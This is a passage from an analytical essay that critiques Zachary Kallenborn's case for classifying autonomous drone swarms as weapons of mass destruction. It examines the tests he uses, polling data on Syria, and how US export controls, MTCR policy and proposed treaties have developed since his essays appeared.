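A weapon can be indiscriminate because its effects drift away from the place its user chose, as gas does in the wind, or because it can't tell which people in that place are lawful targets. The 2019 essay is about drift, which sensor drones might reduce while a person still chose the target. The 2020 essay is about the choice of target, and a swarm that measured the wind perfectly could still attack a column of refugees.

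The July essay blurs this when it compares a drone's mistaken identification to an "errant wind". Choussat, by contrast, calls swarms "far more precise, controllable" than chemical or biological weapons because an attacker could confine them to one city. Both comparisons are fair, because Choussat means control over the area and Kallenborn means the choice of victim. But if the 2019 argument is right, it is a problem for the moral test. The study counts chemical weapons as WMD partly because they drift, so swarms that solved this problem would make chemical weapons look less like WMD by that standard.

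### How one mistake could spread

Kallenborn also describes a danger specific to swarms, in which one drone's error spreads to the rest. In a hypothetical example, one drone mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military transport and tells the others that such vehicles are acceptable targets. They accept the message as fact, and the whole swarm starts to attack them. The Mexican lawyer Jimena Sofía Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, gives a similar hypothetical example, in which one drone's error about a school bus leads the others to attack more school buses.

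This could happen, but it depends on the rules for sharing information. Suppose each drone wrongly identifies 1 civilian vehicle in 100 as military. If the swarm attacks whenever any one drone reports a target, more drones mean more false alarms. If three drones have to agree, and their errors are independent, all three will misidentify only one civilian vehicle in a million.

But the drones' errors probably would not be independent. Drones with the same cameras and software will tend to misread the same vehicle in the same way, so checking with two more of them adds little. This is a serious problem, but it also affects large groups of drones that don't communicate, because a thousand identical drones can all make the same mistake. Communication can make such errors worse or help catch them, so it does not by itself show that swarms are less discriminate than other autonomous weapons.

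### The test missing from the essay

The Air Force study also asks whether a weapon does harm by unusual means, a third test that the July essay leaves out. Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons do, through means such as radiation, poisoning and disease. Their harm can continue long after an attack, and defenders need special equipment, including protective suits, vaccines and radiation detectors. Kallenborn finds that swarms fail this test, since a grenade does the same kind of harm whether or not a drone carries it.

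Kallenborn doesn't explain why passing two of the three tests is enough. He could reply that some accepted WMD also fail one. By his own account, radiological weapons don't easily cause mass casualties, yet the UN definition includes them. That would be a reasonable defence, but it would make WMD a loose category, and whether a new weapon belongs in it would be a matter of judgement.

The missing test also matters in practice, because much of what governments do about WMD responds to these unusual means of harm. Gas masks and vaccines are useless against drones, but defenders have many more ways to stop a drone than a nuclear warhead or a cloud of nerve agent. The study cites a count of 537 counter-drone systems on the market, and mentions nets and ordinary guns. Kallenborn therefore rates swarms as potentially very effective against unprotected crowds but poor as a strategic deterrent, because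 a deterrent must be a weapon the enemy can't expect to defeat.

### The Syria polls

Kallenborn uses a 2012 poll to answer the charge that the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" misleads the public. Only 17% of Americans wanted their military involved in Syria's civil war. Support rose to 63% if the Syrian government used chemical weapons on its people, and to 70% if it lost control of its stockpile. Since the questions specified chemical weapons, he concludes that these are enough by themselves to change people's minds, and that the fear that the public confuses them with nuclear weapons is "unfounded".

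The full results are less striking. ABC News' *Few Back U.S. Military Role in Syria* (2012) reports that 69% would also have supported involvement if Syria attacked nearby American allies, a question that didn't mention chemical weapons. It also reports that 62% supported a no-fly zone without ground troops, regardless of what Syria did. Respondents seem to have been reluctant to intervene in general but willing when given a specific reason or a limited plan.

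Support also shrank as the question became less hypothetical. In April 2013, the Pew Research Center (2013) found 45% in favour of military action and 31% against if chemical use were confirmed. In August, a gas attack near Damascus killed a reported 1,429 people. Days later, the pollsters behind the 2012 survey asked about missile strikes. Langer Research Associates' *Six in 10 Oppose U.S.-Only Strike on Syria* (2013) reports 36% for and 59% against, with support reaching 46% if allies took part. Because the wording had changed from "involvement" to missile strikes, the 36% isn't strictly comparable with the 2012 figure, but the pollsters still read the result as a rethinking. Support was higher again in April 2017, when one poll taken after another gas attack and an American strike in response had 56% in favour of airstrikes.

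Even at face value, the 2012 poll can't show whether the WMD label affects opinion. It didn't ask one group about "chemical weapons" and a similar group about "weapons of mass destruction" and compare their answers. People who had heard the two phrases together for a decade may already have confused chemical weapons with nuclear ones. Kallenborn also needs the label to have some effect, because later in the same essay he suggests that public belief in a weapon's capacity for mass destruction could influence how states behave. If people react to gas and not to the label, calling a swarm a WMD may not change their opinion.

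### How others have responded

No published work seems to directly rebut Kallenborn's classification. Scholars have argued more broadly that writers overestimate autonomous swarms and forget how much the swarms depend on other weapons. That would weaken Kallenborn's claim about the harm swarms can cause, but it doesn't address what should count as a WMD.

Press coverage mostly repeated the argument. DroneXL's *Swarm drones could become the U.S. Army's new weapons of mass destruction?* (2020) relayed an article in The National Interest, and HSToday's *Should Killer Drone Swarms Be Considered Weapons of Mass Destruction?* relayed one in Popular Mechanics. AviationPros' *U.S. Army's New Drone Swarm May Be a Weapon of Mass Destruction* carried the opening of a Forbes piece, which said that a lethal swarm the army was working on fitted Kallenborn's description. That swarm was meant to kill tanks,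 which are easier to recognise than soldiers, so it is a doubtful example of a weapon that can't discriminate.

The most substantial criticism of the term "WMD" predates Kallenborn's essay. In 2013 Al Mauroni, whose Air Force centre later published Kallenborn's study, argued that the term had been useful in Cold War arms control until other agencies stretched it. The Justice Department applied it to explosives and to any quantity of a chemical or biological agent. Mauroni wanted to keep "WMD" for diplomacy about states' nuclear, biological and chemical programmes, and to say "unconventional weapons" elsewhere. By that standard, adding drone swarms would repeat the mistake. Kallenborn's objection to "unconventional" is logically sound, but it doesn't answer Mauroni's practical complaint that an overly broad term leaves officials unsure what to do.

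Other writers have independently reached conclusions like Kallenborn's. Jutta Weber, a professor of media studies, writes in *Autonomous drone swarms and the contested imaginaries of artificial intelligence* (2023) that coordinated drones "can easily be turned into WMDs". She doesn't cite Kallenborn or propose a test for what counts as a WMD. She is mainly interested in how people picture the danger, and prefers *Slaughterbots* to the Terminator films because its drones have no will of their own and only carry out a program.

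Viveros Álvarez uses tests close to Kallenborn's, though her text doesn't name him. She goes further, arguing that swarms of thousands will be "inherently indiscriminate and disproportionate" because no operator could control them, and that they could meet any threshold of destruction. But one of the legal opinions she relies on describes nuclear weapons as able to "kill millions" in a single use. No swarm now in prospect could kill nearly that many, and Kallenborn says swarms are unlikely to match the largest nuclear weapons.

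Kallenborn's wording has varied. START's *Swarms of Mass Destruction*, for a talk in February 2021, gave a fairly narrow version of the claim, comparing swarms to chemical weapons, non-contagious biological weapons and possibly low-yield nuclear weapons. The abstract of his later handbook chapter says that "drone swarms are new weapons of mass destruction". It does not limit the claim to armed and fully autonomous swarms, although his argument depends on that limit.

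Choussat offers the strongest recent support for the worry behind classifying autonomous swarms as weapons of mass destruction. He argues that an attacker who doesn't care which people die could avoid the hardest problem in autonomous warfare and rely mostly on existing technology. His evidence is mostly that the components work separately, which doesn't prove that a complete weapon would work at scale. Little of his argument depends on the drones communicating, which again suggests that autonomy matters more than swarming.

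Readers challenged Choussat in comments under a copy of the article, *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*. One wrote that conventional weapons can also cause mass destruction if an army uses them indiscriminately, and that existing law forbids this. Another thought that identifying targets would remain the main limit, because armies usually want to spare some of the people in an area. Choussat agreed that this is true of most conventional fighting, but not of terrorism or threats against a city. He expects drones to become able to distinguish targets eventually, but thinks it will always be cheaper to leave out the extra sensors and computing power. If so, some governments may build indiscriminate swarms even after drones can distinguish targets.

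## What the essays asked of the US government, and what followed

The 2019 War on the Rocks essay ends with requests to five parts of the US government. Kallenborn and Bleek wanted the Defense Department to study CBRN uses of swarms, because its research seemed to cover only basic swarming ability. They also asked for red-team studies, in which analysts play the enemy, of how swarms could help a hostile state, especially with chemical and biological weapons.

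The Pentagon has kept paying for swarms, mostly for ordinary combat. In 2017 DARPA, its research agency, began a programme to give infantry fighting in cities swarms of about 250 drones and ground robots. In August 2023 the department announced Replicator, which aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years to counter China's larger forces. More recently it has run the Swarm Forge competition. These programmes would probably exist even if Kallenborn and Bleek had written nothing. A red-team study of chemical or biological attack would most likely be secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the department has done one.

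The essays also called on the intelligence agencies to gather information on adversaries' swarm research, particularly China's. How the agencies responded is also secret, but they had good reason to do this even without the essays, since China's interest in swarms was publicly known.

Kallenborn and Bleek asked the Department of Homeland Security to fund detectors and decontamination equipment small enough for small drones to carry, and swarms that could coordinate while spread over a wide area. Such a swarm could carry several types of sensor and compare their readings, which would reduce false alarms. This is the least controversial of the five requests because the equipment would also be useful after an accident at a chemical plant.

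### Export rules for drones that can swarm

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security licenses exports of civilian goods that also have military uses. Kallenborn and Bleek wanted it to restrict exports of swarming-capable drones and related technology, above all anything that might improve the delivery of chemical or biological weapons.

Part of this was already American policy. The State Department controls exports of military goods through its munitions list, and the version in the Federal Register (2013) includes flight control systems for drones "with swarming capability". The list defines these as drones that interact to avoid collisions and stay together or, if armed, to coordinate their targeting. This is close to the definition Kallenborn and Bleek used six years later, but they don't mention it in their essay.

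The Commerce Department had also begun to consider the question. In November 2018, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018) asked for public comment on dozens of technologies that the bureau might control, including "swarming technology", self-assembling robots and smart dust. Neither step can be credited to the essay.

Export policy for drones has since mostly moved in the opposite direction. In June 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Unleashing American Drone Dominance", that told the Commerce Department to speed up exports of American civilian drones. The first rule under the order, in the Federal Register (2026), took effect on 20 January 2026. Companies no longer need a licence to export drones with less than an hour's endurance to most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their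 export controls. They can also export some long-range cargo drones and crop-spraying drones to close partners without an individual licence, provided they notify the government and report the exports.

The 2019 essay called for tighter rules on technology such as spraying drones. The practical change is small, though. The bureau expected only about 30 fewer licence applications a year, and the countries that benefit are American partners.

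A second rule went further on 13 August 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) raised the endurance at which national security controls begin from 30 minutes to three hours, and lifted those controls from software and technology for drones below the new limit. *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs*, the law firm Steptoe's guide to the rule, explains that drones the old rule treated as sensitive are already available worldwide. Some restrictions remain, including licence requirements for military users and tighter controls on drones that carry certain thermal cameras, lasers or navigation equipment. Armed drones fall under the State Department's munitions list, which covers armed aircraft with or without a pilot, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

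On the day of the second rule, the president also imposed tariffs on some imported drones and parts. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Issues Final Rule Easing Drone Export Controls* (2026) describes both measures as support for American industry, and DLA Piper (2026) says the reason for the tariffs was excessive reliance on foreign manufacturers, particularly Chinese ones. A government worried about that reliance wants American companies to sell more drones, so it has little interest in new export limits.

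The two 2026 rules sort civilian drones by endurance, range, payload and equipment. They therefore treat a quadcopter the same whether or not it can join a swarm, unless its makers designed it for military use. The State Department (2025) used similar criteria for undersea drones. One entry on its munitions list covers uncrewed vessels rated above 3,000 pounds that can operate without human interaction for more than 24 hours or 70 nautical miles. That entry would not cover a swarm of small submarine-hunting drones, no matter how well they communicated with each other.

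### The Missile Technology Control Regime

Kallenborn and Bleek asked the State Department to judge whether existing treaties do enough to discourage the spread of swarms suited to CBRN uses, and in particular to consider how to include swarming in the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). The MTCR is an informal agreement, dating from 1987, in which 35 states restrict exports of missiles and drones able to deliver WMD. Its strictest limits apply to systems that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. As the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* explains, exports of these systems face a "strong presumption of denial".

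The limits apply to each aircraft separately, which is why swarms are a problem for the regime. A thousand small drones could do great harm although none could lift close to 500 kilograms. Applying the limit to their combined payload would not solve this, because the explosive in Kallenborn's benchmark swarm of 1,000 drones weighs only about 184 kilograms in total. American rules based on the regime also cover lighter drones with a range of 300 kilometres and some sprayers, but many small drones are outside those categories too. To cover swarms properly, the members would have to control the software and communication equipment that connect the drones.

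Instead, the United States made it easier to export large drones. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *U.S. Eases Export Controls on Drones* reports that the White House acted alone in July 2020, after two years of talks with the regime's other members failed. The White House announced that it would treat some large drones with a top speed under 800 kilometres an hour as if they were in the regime's less restricted category. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*, the Biden administration kept this policy.

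In September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review drone exports much as it does those of crewed fighter aircraft. Reuters' *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (2025) reported that the change opened the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 Reapers, large armed drones. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* notes that the department promised its reviews would still guard against the spread of WMD and the means to deliver them. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* defends selling more capable American drones and missiles to chosen partners as "part of the solution".

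That defence is partly convincing for Reapers, since a partner that can't buy American drones may buy Chinese ones. A Reaper is also a single large aircraft, so selling more of them doesn't directly spread swarms. But the reinterpretations make the essay's proposal harder to carry out, because the United States would have to persuade other members to accept a new restriction on swarms after loosening the existing ones for its own exports.

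### Old treaties and a limit of 1,000 drones

In the 2020 essay, Kallenborn looks for legal limits on swarms in existing treaties. The Outer Space Treaty and the Seabed Treaty forbid states from stationing weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on the sea floor. If armed, fully autonomous swarms are WMD, the treaties ban stationing them in either place. Kallenborn concedes that swarms could be useful there, since they need no life support. He thinks states may have to accept the limits anyway, because abandoning the treaties could open space and the seabed to nuclear weapons.

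This is a clever use of old law, but it wouldn't restrict much. The treaties limit where states may station weapons, so a state could still build an autonomous swarm and use it on land. Drones that swim above the sea floor would probably fall outside the Seabed Treaty. A state could also avoid both treaties by having a person approve each target, since the swarm would no longer be fully autonomous. The other parties would also first have to accept Kallenborn's classification, which no government is known to have done.

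Kallenborn also suggests a treaty restricting swarms of more than 1,000 drones. He acknowledges that an adversary might just build a swarm of 999, but argues that the treaty would still reduce the risk from a 10,000-drone swarm, which would make it simpler for the United States to plan and buy its defences.

That is a fair answer to the objection, since almost any numerical limit gives people a reason to stop just short of it. Counting the drones in a swarm would be harder, because a state could keep ten separate swarms of 999 drones and join them with a software update shortly before an attack. Inspectors can count the drones in a warehouse, but they would have to examine the software to learn whether they were looking at one swarm or ten. The limit also wouldn't cover drones en masse, such as the hundreds of Shaheds in a Russian raid.

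Governments have discussed autonomous weapons mainly in Geneva, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its members asked a group of experts to propose elements of a possible agreement and report to the review conference in November 2026. These talks have been about human control over the use of force, not the size of swarms, and they concern conventional weapons, whereas Kallenborn classifies some swarms as weapons of mass destruction. But in his 2024 brief on the spread of swarms, Kallenborn points out that any new restriction on autonomous weapons would also apply to autonomous swarms.

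This looks like a better route than a limit on numbers. It deals directly with the machine's choice of target, which Kallenborn objects to most, and nobody has to agree on what counts as a WMD. But the convention works by consensus, so one unwilling military power can block an agreement. Inspectors would also find it hard to prove that a person really controlled each attack.

### A single strategy for weapons of mass destruction

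The 2021 essay is about how the US government organises its work on WMD. Mauroni and colleagues counted at least three separate strategies, covering military defence, terrorism, and incidents inside the United States. They wanted the National Security Council, which coordinates policy for the president, to replace the 2002 document with one national strategy. The new strategy would assign roles to each department, and the council would consult academics and nongovernmental organisations while writing it.

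Syria was one of their examples of why definitions mattered. The United States threatened the Syrian government over sarin, a nerve agent, and later bombed it, but made no comparable effort to rid the country of chlorine weapons, although the Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of both in war. If Washington now warns another government not to use "chemical weapons", that government can't easily tell which response to expect.

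The four authors didn't settle how to define "weapons of mass destruction", or whether to expand, supplement or drop the term. They also left open whether drone swarms, cyber weapons or nanotechnology aerosols belong in the category, and how well existing controls would work against them.

Four months later, the lead author gave an answer that differs sharply from Kallenborn's. In *Envisioning a New Strategy to Counter Great Power Use*, Mauroni (2022) limited WMD to nuclear, biological and chemical weapons that can kill or injure more than a thousand people in one event. He wanted the national strategy to cover only such weapons developed by states for military operations. Under his definition, a drone swarm with conventional explosives would not be a WMD even if it killed 10,000 people. He also suggested that if senior leaders weren't interested in a national strategy, they should say so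 and let each department make its own plans.

The government has mostly continued with separate plans. In March 2023 President Biden signed a memorandum on WMD terrorism and the security of nuclear and radioactive material. Later that year the Pentagon replaced its 2014 strategy for countering WMD. C-UAS Hub's *Strategy for Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2023) describes the new version as shifting focus from terrorism and insurgency to China and Russia. Mauroni had wanted that shift, but the Pentagon was making it across its whole defence strategy and would probably have made it here without his advice. Neither document is the single national strategy proposed in the essay.

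The WMD centre at the National Defense University reposted the opening of the essay by Mauroni, Kallenborn and colleagues (2021) eight days after it appeared, which is some evidence that the essay reached specialists in government. But Carus, who co-wrote it, was an emeritus professor there, so the repost is only weak evidence of wider influence.

The official use of "WMD" broadened in December 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order designating illicit fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, as a weapon of mass destruction. The 2021 essay had criticized the lack of a clear remedy in American policy for shipments of fentanyl from China, but it hadn't proposed this designation. The order shows that a president can extend the label without applying a general test like Kallenborn's. It also adds to the confusion over definitions that the four authors wanted the government to clear up.

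### Whether controls could slow the spread

Export controls may burden ordinary buyers without stopping anyone determined to build a swarm, because farmers, surveyors and film crews use drones and many countries make the parts. Kallenborn's 2024 brief contains good evidence for this objection. Of 53 components that investigators identified in Iran's Shahed-136 drone, 40 came from Western countries, despite years of sanctions. The 2021 essay also concedes that export controls work less well on technologies that depend on digital files and have civilian uses, including drone control systems. That concession is in tension with the request Kallenborn and Bleek made to Commerce two years earlier.

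In the 2024 brief, Kallenborn expects swarms to spread unevenly, because a state that has drones can't necessarily use a swarm in war. It needs the aircraft, their payloads, control stations and a system that manages the swarm. Its army then has to work out what the swarm is for, train people, move the drones to the front and replace the ones it loses. Ukraine lost an estimated 10,000 drones a month. Some governments may not want swarms at all. Germany refused to arm its drones until April 2022, and commanders may distrust a weapon that could attack the wrong target.

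The difficulty also depends on the type of swarm. Engineering students at MIT designed the small drones that the Pentagon tested in a group of 103, so many states may be able to build a simple swarm. A swarm of Reapers would require an advanced aircraft industry as well as the software to connect them.

Most of these barriers would hinder an army that wants to fight a long war with swarms. They matter less for the danger in the 2020 essay, so uneven spread is more reassuring about the balance of power between states than about mass killing. An attacker who plans a single massacre of civilians doesn't have to replace 10,000 drones a month, and may not care if the swarm kills the wrong people. But the attacker would still have to obtain a great many drones and make them work together, which is a serious obstacle for most terrorist groups.

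Kallenborn admits that software, the most important ingredient of a drone swarm, is hard to control. At least 38 states had armed drones by 2020, and to turn them into swarms they mainly need software that fits on a thumb drive, or people who can write it. He thinks established arms companies will usually obey export rules because they depend on their governments' trust. He worries more about start-ups that don't know the rules and universities that don't recognise the military value of their research, so he wants governments to work with both. Working with them is more practical than restricting every drone that could swarm, because far fewer people can write good swarm software than can buy a drone.

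He also recommends joint research on defences, which could reduce the value of swarms without a treaty or an export ban. High-powered microwave weapons can disable many drones at once and need only electricity to fire. But their range is short, and one American model, Leonidas, costs about $16.5 million per system, so a country could afford to protect only some of the places a swarm might attack.
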